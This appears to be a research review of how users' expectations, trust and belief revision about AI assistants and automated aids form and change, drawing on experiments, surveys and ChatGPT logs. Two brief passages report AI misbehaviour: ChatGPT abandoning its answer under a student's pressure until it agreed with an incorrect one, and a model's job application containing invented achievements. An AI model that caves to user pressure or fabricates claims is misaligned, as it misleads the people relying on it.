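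Each participant saw a landing page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, next to those of other models from the same company. A third of participants, the matched group, saw the page for the model they would use. The oversold group saw the page for a better model, and the undersold group saw the page for a worse one. Someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5, or the other way round.

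Everyone then did three tasks with the model, in the same order and for at least five minutes each. They tried to reproduce a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny phrases from sets of initials. For C, R, T and W, one high-scoring answer was "Cats Request Tuna Weekends". The best entry in each task won $10.

The table gives average ratings before use and two results from the initials task. Similarity measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely a participant's answers matched the model's wording.

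| | Oversold | Matched | Undersold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| Expected intelligence (1–7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 |
| Initials task: model met expectations (1–3) | 2.06 | 1.98 | 2.37 |
| Initials task: similarity to model's wording | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Before using the model, the oversold group rated it significantly higher than the undersold group did on both scales. Most of the difference in expected intelligence came from underselling, which lowered the rating by 0.54 points relative to the matched group, while overselling raised it by only 0.13. Khadpe and colleagues found the same pattern with their travel bot.

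The paper is inconsistent about when people gave these first ratings. Its description of the procedure puts them before the landing page, in which case the page could not have caused the difference, but the rest of the paper puts them after it. The later timing is probably right, since random assignment alone would very rarely produce so large a gap in expected intelligence (p = 0.0009).

After the three tasks, the oversold group had lowered its ratings and the undersold group had raised them, but the two groups' ratings still differed. The matched group's ratings also fell slightly. The further the description was from the truth, the more people changed their ratings. This pattern does not show that the description had a lasting effect, because if everyone had ended up with the same opinion, those who started furthest from it would also have changed the most.

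The remaining gap is better evidence, especially given which models each group used. The page showed one of the same three models, so the company's best model could not be oversold and its worst could not be undersold. As a result, two-thirds of the oversold group had the weakest model, and two-thirds of the undersold group had the strongest. The oversold group still gave higher ratings.

The same imbalance makes the findings on prompting harder to interpret. In the initials task, oversold users sent more messages, which were shorter and came in quicker succession, and they more often gave bare commands such as "Try again". Undersold users were more collaborative, building on the model's last answer, for example by asking it to keep an animal theme but make it funnier. Morabito and colleagues attribute these differences to the descriptions. But oversold users were also more likely to have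 a model that kept producing dull phrases, which is a good reason to type "Try again" whatever they had read about it. Group averages cannot separate the two explanations. The differences were also small or inconsistent in the other two tasks.

### Quality and opinions

People produced better work with better models, but the description had no detectable effect on quality. GPT-5 scored each submission from 1 to 5 on qualities such as persuasiveness or humour. Each step up from a company's weakest model to its strongest raised the overall score by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step from undersold to matched to oversold raised it by 0.14, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. That estimate is about a third of the effect of a better model, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit from optimism. The real model made no detectable difference to the pictures, but the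 same image generator, DALL-E 3, drew all of them.

Morabito and colleagues also examined what predicted how much people changed their ratings after use. They used separate regressions to estimate how many standard deviations a rating changes when a predictor rises by one.

| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score of the work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
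| Gain in confidence at the tasks | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The quality score was the only variable that did not significantly predict either change. Morabito and colleagues conclude that people's opinions change with their experience of using a model, not with what they produce. If so, user ratings are a questionable basis for ranking or training models.

The data do not fully support the conclusion. Asking users whether a model met their expectations is close to asking whether their opinion of it rose, so a strong association between the two is unsurprising. Morabito and colleagues reply that the questions used different scales at different times, and that confidence, which concerns the user rather than the model, gave a similar result. But a person who feels that things went well may report both more confidence and a better opinion of the model, without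 either causing the other.

The quality score is also a poor guide to what users thought of their own work. Participants never saw the score. When three human raters scored a sample of the submissions, the average correlation between their scores was only 0.30 overall and 0.23 for the initials task. GPT-5's scores correlated with the human average at 0.30 overall and 0.16 for the initials task. If people disagree this much about what is funny, a user may like a phrase that scores badly. The scores did distinguish strong models from weak ones, so they were not just noise, but they are too rough to establish that users ignored their own judgment of quality.

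The classification of messages as collaborative or directive was also rough. A language model labeled them, and its labels matched the human consensus only fairly well (a kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Morabito and colleagues point out that such random mistakes are more likely to hide a difference between groups than to create one.

The groups differed most on the initials task, which was both the last and the most open-ended. A description may matter more when there is no right answer, or its effects may build up as people keep working. The task order was fixed, so the experiment can't separate these two explanations. The experiment also lasted only one session. People who often used chatbots were affected about as much as people who did not, which suggests that general familiarity with chatbots gives little protection against a misleading description of a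 particular one.

### Why advice and writing differ

Framing can change the result directly when a person has to accept or reject advice. Suppose a person working alone is right with probability h and a model is right with probability m. They answer yes-or-no questions, and when they disagree the person switches to the model's answer with probability s, whether or not the model is right. The person's final accuracy is then

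h + s(m − h).

If the person is right 60% of the time and the model 80%, a description that makes the person switch to the model's answer 50% of the time instead of 30% raises final accuracy from 66% to 70%. If the model is right only 50% of the time, the same description lowers final accuracy from 57% to 55%. If the person and the model are equally accurate, more switching changes which questions the person gets right but not how many.

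When the model writes the product, the user's opinion of the model has less chance to affect the result. GPT-5 will draft a competent job application even for someone who thinks it is GPT-3.5. Morabito and colleagues say this is why trust and quality can change independently in their experiment but not in advice studies.

The explanation holds only if people use the model. Participants had to work with it for at least five minutes per task, but someone who expects little of a tool at work may never open it. Their work would then lack whatever the tool could have contributed, and the description would have affected its quality after all.

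The result also depends on what counts as quality. The job application that received a perfect score listed six straight quarters above the sales target and 95% customer retention. These achievements were invented, which was harmless because the applicant, J. Doe, was fictional and accuracy was not part of the scoring. A real applicant would have to notice such claims and remove them. The experiment didn't test whether people who think they have the best model are worse at doing this.

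### Why low expectations may last longer

Barg-Walkow and Rogers found that low expectations outlasted high ones, while Morabito and colleagues found a lasting gap between the two. These results may not conflict. Barg-Walkow and Rogers could compare each group's belief with the aid's true reliability to tell which group was wrong. Morabito and colleagues could not do this because a chatbot has no true intelligence score out of seven, so the gap they found could come from oversold users who still overrated their model, undersold users who still underrated theirs, or both. Their experiment also ended after one session, while the high expectations in the other study had a full day to fade.

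It is still unclear why the low claim of 60% lasted, since it and the high claim of 90% were both 15 points from the true figure of 75%.

One reason users give up a high claim sooner than a low one is that errors are stronger evidence against a high claim than successes are against a low one. Suppose an aid gets 15 of 20 tasks right. That record is about six times as likely from an aid that is 75% reliable as from one that is 90% reliable, but less than three times as likely as from one that is 60% reliable. Even a rational user would therefore give up the high claim sooner. Such a user would soon give up the low claim too, since after 75 successes in 100 tasks, the evidence favours 75% over 60% by almost 150 to 1.

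People also tend to underestimate automation that makes errors, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a study of how people decide with automated aids. Yin and colleagues cite related work by Yu and colleagues, in which a system's failures affected trust more than its successes did. This tendency would make the effect of high expectations seem to disappear. Suppose an aid is 75% reliable but seems 70% reliable because its errors stand out, and people still give the original claim a quarter of the weight in their estimate. Someone who had heard 90% would estimate 75%, which is correct, while someone who had heard 60% would estimate 67.5%. The claim would have influenced both people equally, but for the first it would have offset the underestimate caused by the errors. If this explanation is right, people who heard the true figure should also estimate slightly too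 low, at about 71% in this example.

Low expectations can also last because people who hold them avoid the system and never see it succeed. This cannot explain much in Barg-Walkow and Rogers' experiments, where the groups used the aid about equally. The explanation is more plausible outside the laboratory, where a user who expects an assistant to be useless can close it.

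## How users compare experience with expectation

Expectation-confirmation theory is the main theory in information-systems research of how the gap between users' expectations and experience affects their satisfaction and continued use. Direct tests of the theory have given conflicting results, and many surveys presented as support for it never measured what people expected before they used the system.

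### From flu vaccines to online banking

The theory began in consumer research. In *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions*, Oliver (1980) proposed that satisfaction depends on what a person expected of a product and on disconfirmation, which is how much better or worse the product seemed than expected. Satisfaction then affects the person's attitude to the product and whether they intend to buy it again. Oliver tested this in a two-stage field study of flu vaccination and found support for it among both people who had the vaccine and people who did not.

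In this theory, a high expectation sets a standard that the product may fail to meet, but it can also raise satisfaction directly. According to a review of the theory by Newcastle University, people may rely on their expectations when a complex technology's performance is hard to judge. Marta can't easily tell whether an answer about sales tax is right, so her belief that the assistant is excellent may affect how satisfied she is with it.

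Bhattacherjee (2001), in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance*, adapted the theory to explain why people keep using a system. Bhattacherjee replaced the intention to buy again with the intention to continue using the system, and dropped performance as a separate variable, assuming that confirmation, the match between expectation and performance, already reflected it. The model's only remaining measure of expectation was perceived usefulness, which is users' belief, after some use, that the system helps them work better.

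The resulting model has five links. If Marta feels that the assistant has met her expectations, she should find it more useful and be more satisfied with it. Finding it useful should add to her satisfaction, and both should make her more inclined to keep using it.

Bhattacherjee tested these links in the late 1990s by mailing a questionnaire to 1,000 customers of an online bank. Only 122 replied, but their answers supported all five links, and the model explained 41% of the variation in their intention to continue. Vedadi and Warkentin repeated the test in 2015 with 256 American students who used mobile banking (*Continuance Intention on Using Mobile Banking Applications*, 2016). They again found support for all five links, and this time the model explained 67% of the variation.

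Confirmation was strongly linked to usefulness in both surveys. A person who scored one standard deviation higher on confirmation scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on usefulness in the original survey and 0.61 higher in the repeat. The link from usefulness to satisfaction was the weakest of the model's five links in both surveys, and a later version of the model leaves it out.

### Two users with the same gap

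To test whether the comparison matters, researchers need to measure expectation before use and experience afterwards. They can then relate both to satisfaction with this equation:

S = b0 + b1E + b2P + b3E² + b4EP + b5P²

Here S is satisfaction, E is expectation and P is experienced performance. The squared terms let the effects of expectation and performance grow or shrink at higher levels. The EP term lets the effect of performance depend on what the person expected.

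Many researchers have used a difference score instead, subtracting expectation from experience and relating satisfaction to the result. The equation then becomes

S = b0 + k(P − E) = b0 − kE + kP.

This forces b2 to equal −b1 and sets b3, b4 and b5 to zero. The researcher therefore assumes, before looking at any data, that an extra point of expectation lowers satisfaction exactly as much as an extra point of experience raises it. The researcher also assumes that a person who expected little and got slightly less is as satisfied as one who expected a lot and got slightly less.

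Brown, Venkatesh and colleagues (2008), in *Expectation confirmation*, fitted the full equation to data from a banking group that was moving 17 of its affiliates to a new computer system. Employees rated how useful and easy to use they expected the system to be, and rated it again four to six months after it arrived. The analysis covered 648 people who had kept the same job. For usefulness, the result was

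S = 4.988 − 0.012E + 0.429P + 0.004E² + 0.039EP − 0.006P²,

where E and P are points above or below 4, the middle of a seven-point scale.

Suppose two employees, Ines and Tom, were each disappointed by one point. Ines expected a 6 and experienced a 5, so her E is 2 and her P is 1. Tom expected a 3 and experienced a 2, so his E is −1 and his P is −2. Their difference scores are identical, but the fitted equation predicts a satisfaction of about 5.5 for Ines and 4.2 for Tom, because Ines rates her system much higher than Tom rates his.

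Now suppose Ines had expected only a 3 and still experienced a 5. Her experience would have exceeded her expectation by two points rather than falling one point short, so a difference score predicts that she would be happier. The fitted equation predicts satisfaction of 5.4, slightly below the 5.5 it predicts when she expects a 6. If she had still expected a 6 but experienced a 2, her predicted satisfaction would have been 3.9.

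In the usefulness equation, only experience and its interaction with expectation were statistically significant. Each extra point of experience added about 0.43 to satisfaction for people with middling expectations and 0.55 for those with the highest possible expectations. For ease of use, only experience was significant. Brown and colleagues conclude that expectations had only a marginal influence on satisfaction, and that earlier researchers found a larger influence partly because of how they measured it.

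Their published figures show how this can happen. Satisfaction has a correlation of 0.66 with experienced usefulness alone, but only about 0.39 with the gap between experienced and expected usefulness. The gap predicts satisfaction because it includes experience, and subtracting expectation makes the prediction worse, so the 0.39 correlation is weaker support for the theory than it appears.

The bank employees gave their expectations after training on the system, so these already reflected some experience. The questions about experience and satisfaction also overlapped, which inflates the apparent effect of experience. An employee who agrees that the system "makes it easier to do my job" will probably also say that continuing to use it would be good.

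It is also possible that expectations mattered in two ways that cancelled out. Suppose that each point of expectation raises satisfaction directly by a, as Oliver's theory allows, and each point of the gap raises it by k. Then

S = b0 + aE + k(P − E) = b0 + (a − k)E + kP.

If a and k are about equal, the coefficient on expectation is close to zero, as it would be if expectation had no effect. The equation can show that raising expectations would make little overall difference, but not whether this is because a and k cancel out or because expectation has no effect.

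### Six rival models

Later work by some of the same researchers gave expectations a larger role. *Expectation Confirmation in Information Systems Research* (Brown, Venkatesh and Goyal, 2014) compared six models using data collected from 1,113 people at two points in time. The models differ in how expectation and experience combine to produce a final opinion of the system. The last column shows the pattern each model implies in the equation.

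| Model | Effect on the final opinion | Pattern in the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Assimilation | Expectation pulls the opinion towards itself | E and P both positive |
| Contrast | Expectation pushes the opinion away, exaggerating the gap | P positive, E negative |
| Generalized negativity | Any gap lowers the opinion, even a pleasant surprise | E² and P² negative, EP positive |
| Assimilation-contrast | Expectation pulls when the gap is small and pushes when it is large | Needs cubed terms as well |
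| Experiences only | Expectation makes no difference | Only P matters |
| Expectations only | Experience makes no difference | Only E matters |

Generalized negativity is plausible at work because a system that does more than people planned for can disrupt how they do their jobs. This can happen even though people usually welcome pleasant surprises. Psychologists have found something similar with employees who receive more from an employer than they expected.

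Assimilation-contrast fitted best for all three outcomes: satisfaction, use and intention to use. Under this theory, people can overlook or explain away a small gap between expectation and experience, but a large gap is too obvious to ignore and may seem even larger than it is. If an assistant deserves a 5 out of 10, a user who expected a 6 might rate it 5.3, while one who expected a 9 might feel cheated and rate it 4.

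This model could explain why earlier studies disagreed, since studies of small gaps would find assimilation and studies of large ones would find contrast. The experiments on descriptions of AI fit this to some extent. Morabito and colleagues found assimilation, since users who had been oversold a chatbot still rated it higher after using it. Khadpe and colleagues found contrast when they likened a travel bot to a toddler and then had a competent human write its replies, which must have produced a very large gap.

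The model's flexibility is attractive but makes it hard to refute. Unless researchers say in advance how large a gap must be before assimilation turns into contrast, they can explain either result afterwards. The model also requires cubed terms because the effect of expectation changes direction twice, and a curve with more bends can more easily fit accidental patterns in the data. Brown and colleagues had tested cubed terms in the 2008 bank study and found that they added nothing significant.

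A related paper, *Expectation Confirmation in Technology Use* (2012), also uses data from 1,113 people at two points in time. It combines assimilation-contrast theory, which accounts for the size of the gap between expectation and experience, with prospect theory, which accounts for its direction. In prospect theory, a loss affects people more than an equal gain, so falling one point short of expectations should have a larger effect than exceeding them by one point.

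A third field study supported another model, generalized negativity. Venkatesh and Goyal, in *Expectation Disconfirmation and Technology Adoption* (2010, reposted 2022), followed 1,143 employees for six months as their employer introduced a new technology. Both disappointment and pleasant surprise were associated with a lower intention to keep using it, as the model predicts.

Venkatesh co-wrote all these papers, and the methods were similar, so differences between research groups are unlikely to explain the disagreement. The choice of outcome may explain it, because the 2008 study measured satisfaction while Venkatesh and Goyal measured intention to use the system, and a pleasantly surprised employee could be satisfied with a system without planning to use it more. The gaps between expectation and experience may also have differed in size. At the bank, the average rating for usefulness fell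 only from 5.6 to 4.9, which may have left too few large gaps to reveal contrast.

None of these researchers assigned expectations at random. An employee who expects a lot from new software may be better with computers, or have a job that the software suits, and either could affect satisfaction. The experiments in which researchers oversold or undersold a system avoid this problem, though most lasted only hours or days.

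The practical advice depends on which model is right. If the contrast model is right, a company should undersell its AI assistant so that users are pleasantly surprised. If the assimilation-contrast model is right, it might do better to oversell slightly. If the bank results hold generally, it should work on improving the assistant instead.

### Asking afterwards

Bhattacherjee's model is much easier to test than the full equation, because researchers can send existing users a single questionnaire that asks whether the system met their expectations. Brown and colleagues argue that answers to this question are unreliable. They cite research by Irving and Meyer in which people's current experience disproportionately influenced whether they said a job had met their expectations. People also tend to misremember their past beliefs as closer to what happened, and to play down mismatches between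 the two.

Suppose a teacher started using a chatbot in the hope that it would mark essays. It marked them badly but wrote good quiz questions, and the teacher now uses it for those every week. If a researcher asks whether the chatbot has met expectations, the teacher may well say yes. That answer would reflect how the teacher feels about the quiz questions now, but the researcher would record that the chatbot had met the teacher's original expectations.

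Users may be asked about expectations they formed years earlier. The students in Vedadi and Warkentin's survey had used mobile banking for an average of three years, so many were judging the app against expectations from their teens. Their answers about confirmation (whether the app had met their expectations) and satisfaction had a correlation of 0.76. The students may have been satisfied because the app met their expectations, or they may have assumed it met their expectations because they were satisfied. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish these explanations, and Vedadi and Warkentin say that such results are only preliminary evidence.

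Surveys of current users also leave out the people who were disappointed enough to stop. If a third of an app's customers deleted it in the first month, a survey in the third year would find the rest fairly content.

Asking beforehand has problems too. Newcastle University notes that employees may report the expectations they think their managers want to hear. Others may know too little about a technology to have particular expectations, which is why some early Windows users were satisfied with an unstable system. But at least later experience can't affect answers that people have already given.

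### Teachers who use generative AI

Researchers have since applied Bhattacherjee's model to generative AI, usually with a single questionnaire. For *The impact of coercive, normative, and mimetic Stress on Chinese teachers' continuance*, Jia, Cui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 437 teachers in primary, secondary and higher education. The questions were about generative AI in general rather than a particular model, so one teacher might have been judging a much better system than another.

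All five of Bhattacherjee's links held. The table shows how many standard deviations each outcome rises when a variable linked to it rises by one.

| Link | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Confirmation to usefulness | 0.63 |
| Confirmation to satisfaction | 0.32 |
| Usefulness to satisfaction | 0.47 |
| Usefulness to intention to continue | 0.41 |
| Satisfaction to intention to continue | 0.36 |

Confirmation affects intention through three routes in this model. The route through usefulness alone contributes 0.63 × 0.41, or 0.26, the one through satisfaction alone 0.32 × 0.36, or 0.12, and the one through usefulness and then satisfaction 0.63 × 0.47 × 0.36, or 0.11. The total is about 0.48, which would make confirmation very important if the links were causal.

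Teachers rated their agreement with three statements: that their experience with generative AI had met their expectations, that its performance was consistent with what they had expected, and that their experience had confirmed their expectations. A teacher who expected nonsense could truthfully agree with all three after getting nonsense, but should disagree with at least the second after getting excellent lesson plans. Yet the model treats agreement as a favorable result. Agreement was strongly linked to usefulness and satisfaction, which suggests that many teachers were rating how good the AI was rather than how it compared with their expectations.

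Teachers were also more inclined to keep using AI if their school encouraged it, their profession expected it or they saw colleagues using it, with estimates between 0.12 and 0.21. One teacher said that some colleagues try AI "because it is fashionable" but don't go on to use it regularly.

Jia and colleagues also interviewed 15 of the teachers, some with a high intention to continue using AI and some with a low one. Teachers in both groups worried about accuracy, but those with a low intention emphasized it more. One of them used AI for ideas but said, "I always check the information myself." Another said that having to check everything might mean AI saved no time.

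If this pattern is common, the most careful users may be the most likely to give up on a tool, because checking takes away much of its benefit. A growing share of the remaining users would then be people who check little. Fifteen interviews are too few to establish this, and the survey did not measure how much teachers checked. But if it does happen, it would be a reason not to treat high continued use in a school or firm as a sign that people are using AI well.

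### What students' ChatGPT logs add

Logs can show what people did after an AI disappointed them, which may differ from what they say in a survey. For *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates at an American university, a total of 10,536 messages. The messages date from December 2022 to January 2024, when ChatGPT was much less capable than current systems. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, sorted them into categories, and its labels agreed well with human coders' labels.

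Ammari and colleagues first examined whether events in one week predicted how many messages a student exchanged with ChatGPT in the next. Students tended to use ChatGPT less after weeks with more wrong or inconsistent answers, more frustration, and more attempts to reword a request. Use also fell after weeks in which ChatGPT more often said it couldn't do something. This is roughly what expectation-confirmation theory predicts.

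In Ammari and colleagues' study of students, how often ChatGPT apologized was the strongest predictor of increased use. A one-standard-deviation increase in apologies was associated with about 31 more messages the following week, compared with 18 for the same increase in questions that applied a theory to a problem. They suggest that students value having a failed exchange put right, as well as getting the correct answer, and call this "repair gratification".

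This pattern has simpler explanations. ChatGPT often apologized because a student had complained, so apologies were more common among students who noticed errors and cared enough to argue. A student with a long assignment would also receive more apologies in one week and still be working on it in the next. Ammari and colleagues acknowledge that a heavy workload could affect both weeks. They also warn that their count includes useless apologies. In one conversation, ChatGPT apologized in 15 of 91 turns without fixing the student's code, and the student gave up.

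They then looked at how long students kept using ChatGPT, and here errors appeared to have the opposite effect. Students who received more wrong or inconsistent answers had used it for longer, with a hazard ratio of 0.01 for stopping. Taken literally, a one-unit increase in such answers cut the rate of stopping by 99%.

That figure is too extreme to take literally. The analysis used 23 predictors for only 36 students, and having so little data for each predictor can greatly exaggerate estimates. People who use ChatGPT for longer also have more time to run into errors. Most importantly, Ammari and colleagues counted a student as having stopped at the last message in the donated history, even if the student used ChatGPT again the next day. A long history may therefore just mean that the student started early.

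The logs show that some students persisted through many errors. One spent 141 turns on an exercise in R, a programming language, testing small variations to see which ones ChatGPT would accept. When ChatGPT told another student that it could not see two pages of a colouring book, the student replied with an insult and left. The first student's task made persistence worthwhile, while the second could probably compare the pages by eye. Their reactions therefore reveal little about what they had expected.

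Logs are limited as a test of the theory mainly because they don't directly record what users expected. Ammari and colleagues sorted exchanges into expected and unexpected, but they inferred the expectation from what the student wrote next. Teachers in the survey reported their expectations only in retrospect, and the researchers did not observe their behaviour. Researchers could test the theory better by asking people what they expect before they use a system, recording what they do with it, and including those who quit.

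### From usefulness to trust

Most of this research concerns usefulness, which is not the same as accuracy. A teacher may find AI very useful for suggesting classroom activities even if half the suggestions are bad, because the teacher can discard those in seconds. The same error rate would make it useless for checking historical dates.

Trust relates more closely to whether a system will be right, and researchers have added it to the theory in several ways. One is to treat trust as another reason to keep using a system. Newcastle University describes a study of mobile payments in which adding trust and perceived security improved predictions of who would keep using them.

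In *Using Expectation Disconfirmation Theory and Polynomial Modeling to Understand Trust in Technology*, Lankton, McKnight and colleagues (2016) studied how disconfirmation, the gap between expectation and experience, affects people's intention to trust a technology. They used three settings that differed in how long people had to get to know the technology. When people had less time, the relationship was linear, so each additional point of disconfirmation changed their intention to trust by the same amount. When they had more time, the relationship was nonlinear, so the effect of an additional point depended on how large the gap already was.

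Lankton and colleagues attribute the difference to the maturity of users' expectations. If they are right, the same disappointment could affect new and experienced users' trust differently, and a study of first-time users might not predict how a workforce will react after a year. What counts as a mature expectation of a chatbot is less clear, because someone who has used chatbots since 2022 has firm beliefs about them in general but may know little about a model released last week.

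### Confirmed but mistaken

Whether the outcome is satisfaction or trust, the theory concerns experience as the user perceives it, which excludes errors the user doesn't notice. Suppose Marta expects 98% accuracy and notices only two of the 15 errors in her first 100 answers. The assistant will seem to have been right 98% of the time, so she can truthfully report that it performed as expected. According to every link in Bhattacherjee's model, this would make her more likely to keep using it.

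Joel expects 70% of the assistant's answers to be right, checks them all and finds that 85% are. He should therefore disagree that the assistant performed as he expected. But he now knows how accurate it is, while Marta still overestimates it. If an auditor showed Marta the other 13 errors, her estimate would become more accurate and her satisfaction would probably fall. A firm that judged the assistant by its satisfaction scores could therefore conclude that the product had become worse when oversight had improved.

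Ammari and colleagues found a 141-turn session in which a student insisted on an incorrect answer to a statistics question. ChatGPT changed its answer three times under this pressure and eventually agreed with the student.

A user who notices one error may still miss others. Another student asked how many of four statements about automata, which are abstract models of computers, were true. ChatGPT marked three of them true but gave the total as two. The student pointed out the mismatch, ChatGPT apologized and changed the total to three, and the student wrote "okay thank you". The student could catch the mismatch by counting, but would have needed to know about automata to check whether the three statements were true.

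## How users revise their beliefs after seeing errors

Marta never noticed most of the assistant's errors, so they could not change her mind. When users do notice an error, how far their confidence in the assistant falls depends on how firmly they held their earlier belief and how much weight they give to the latest answer. Some experiments suggest that people give up on good systems after a few mistakes, while others suggest that people revise their beliefs too little. Two simple learning rules help explain how both can happen.

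### Two learning rules

The beta-binomial rule treats a prior expectation as if it were a record of earlier answers. A person with a prior of (a, b) believes what they would believe after seeing a right answers and b wrong ones. If they then see n answers, of which k are correct, their new estimate of the system's accuracy is

(a + k) / (a + b + n).

Suppose two people both expect an assistant to be right 90% of the time. One has used similar tools for months and has a prior of (18, 2), equivalent to having seen 18 right answers and 2 wrong ones. The other has only read an advertisement and has a prior of (1.8, 0.2), equivalent to having seen two answers in total. Both then see the assistant get 6 of 10 answers right. The first person's estimate falls to 24/30, or 80%, and the second's falls to 7.8/12, or 65%.

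The difference is larger still if the first answer they see is wrong. That one error lowers the experienced user's estimate of accuracy from 90% to 86%, and the other user's from 90% to 60%. A sudden loss of confidence can therefore be rational, and may just mean that the person had little reason for their initial confidence. A researcher who asks only for an expected accuracy cannot tell the two users apart, since both would initially say 90%.

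The beta-binomial rule ignores the order of the answers, which makes sense if the system's accuracy never changes. But a vendor can replace the model behind an assistant overnight, and then last month's answers are poor evidence about today's. The delta rule deals with this by giving recent answers more weight. If R is the current estimate, then after each answer

R becomes R + α(outcome − R),

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, one error takes an estimate of 90% down to 81%. One right answer would have raised it only to 91%, because a right answer was less of a surprise. After the error, it takes about six right answers in a row to get back to 90%.

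Under this rule, the order of right and wrong answers matters a great deal. Suppose again that someone starts at 90% and sees 6 right answers in 10. With α = 0.1, they end at 78% if the four errors come first and at 62% if the errors come last.

The beta-binomial rule can be written in the same form, but with a learning rate of 1/(a + b + n), which shrinks as evidence builds up, instead of the constant α. After 1,000 answers, an error would lower the experienced user's estimate by about a tenth of a percentage point under the beta-binomial rule. Under the delta rule, an error would take someone from 90% to 81%, however long they had used the system. Both rules also depend on users finding out whether answers were correct.

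### Tracking an aid whose reliability changes

Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments in which students classified ships on a map into six types with the help of an automated aid. For each ship, students made their own choice, saw the aid's recommendation, and accepted or rejected it. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the aid's next classification would be right.

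The aid's reliability changed without warning. In one experiment, it was right 90% of the time for some students and 60% for others during the first 40 ships, then 75% for everyone. In another, its reliability switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships for two groups and stayed at 75% for the third. In the last experiment, it began at 90%, fell to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships, and then recovered.

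On average, the students' estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability but never fully caught up with it. The aid's most recent answer also had a large effect on their estimates. This was a mistake in this task because the researchers had fixed the number of correct answers in each block of ships, so an error made the next answer slightly more likely to be right.

A 2024 reanalysis of data from 240 of the students compared eight accounts of how they might have learned, including one in which they learned nothing. A two-speed version of the delta rule fitted best. In this version, a person keeps two running estimates, one slow to change and one fast. They normally rely on the slow one, but switch to the fast one when the gap between the two is large enough to suggest that something has changed.

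For example, suppose both estimates start at 90%, the learning rates are 0.05 for the slow estimate and 0.4 for the fast one, and the person switches from the slow estimate to the fast one when the gap exceeds 40 points. After one error, the estimates are 86% and 54%, so the person reports 86%. After a second error, they are 81% and 32%, so the person reports 32%. One right answer then raises them to 82% and 59%, and because the gap is below 40 points again, the person reports 82%. Someone who learns this way can seem to lose most of their confidence in a system and regain it after one right answer.

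The two-speed rule had the best score in seven of the eight experimental groups, after a penalty for its extra complexity. It came second in the eighth, and would have come first without one student who answered unusually. It also scored best in the group whose aid stayed at 75% throughout, so its success does not depend entirely on the sudden changes in the other groups.

The students varied widely, however. For 83% of them, one account clearly fitted better than the rest. The table shows how these students divided among the accounts, with each account's lowest and highest share across the groups.

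| Account of learning | Share of students it fitted best |
|---|---|
| Delta rule, with one speed or two | 26–61% |
| Keep the same estimate until it is clearly wrong, then jump | 9–37% |
| Recall one or a few past answers, favouring recent ones | 0–43% |
| No learning | 7–47% |
| Beta-binomial rule | 0–9% |

A rule that describes the average can therefore be wrong about most individuals. The students who seemed to learn nothing may simply not have been trying. The slider for recording estimates also returned to 50% each time, which could have pulled estimates towards the middle. And classifying ships was the students' only task, whereas people with other work may stop keeping track of an aid's record when they are busy.

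### Half as much as they should

Hutchinson and colleagues' students gave a lot of weight to the latest answer, but people in a newer experiment seemed to give each answer too little. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 Americans did three tasks with a simulated AI assistant. It was right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning a day trip and 90% at answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, saw who was right, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

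How far each person should revise their belief depends on how firmly they held it at first. To measure this, the researchers asked people what they would believe if the AI's next answer turned out right, and if it turned out wrong. Someone who starts at 80% and says 82% and 72% has, in effect, a beta prior of (7.2, 1.8), which carries as much weight as nine observed answers. The beta-binomial rule then gives the correct change after each real answer.

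People revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about 52% as far as the rule required. Biswas and colleagues call this conservatism, a pattern psychologists have found in many other settings. The 52% figure is probably somewhat too low. Many of the hypothetical answers were inconsistent, and the researchers could use fewer than half of the 7,200 rounds in their strictest analysis. Random error in the remaining answers would also make people look more conservative than they were. Looser criteria for excluding answers gave similar results, though, of 47% to 49%.

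The two findings may be compatible, because a person with a fixed learning rate reacts too little at first and too much later. For someone with a weak prior of (1.8, 0.2), the beta-binomial rule gives a learning rate of 0.33 for the first answer they see and about 0.01 after 100 answers, so a fixed rate of 0.1 starts too low and ends up too high. Biswas and colleagues' participants saw ten answers per task, while Hutchinson and colleagues' students saw between 120 and 160.

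### Sharp losses of trust

In Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues' *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), university students used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err.

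One would expect this of people with a perfect automation schema, since any error surprises them. An explanation could help by making errors less surprising. If users know that an aid mistakes shadows for people, they learn little from one false alarm beside a tree.

The explanation also made people trust and rely on the aid more when this was unwarranted. Dzindolet and colleagues had therefore found a way to raise trust that did not necessarily improve calibration. In the warehouse experiment by Mayer and colleagues, younger adults became more cautious after learning which kinds of error to expect. The results may differ because people watch for errors when told which kinds are possible, but excuse them when told why they happen.

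The best-known evidence of sharp losses of trust comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies of forecasting. In three of them, people acted as university admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done relative to their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. The researchers described it as sophisticated and the work of "thoughtful analysts".

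In the first study, 361 people were randomly assigned to four groups. One group saw the results of 15 of the model's forecasts, another made 15 forecasts and saw their own results, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students, with $1 for every forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

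In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. This was true even of people who had seen both the model's and the human's results, although 83% of them had seen the model do better. Among those who had seen the model do better, the effect remained significant in three of the four studies.

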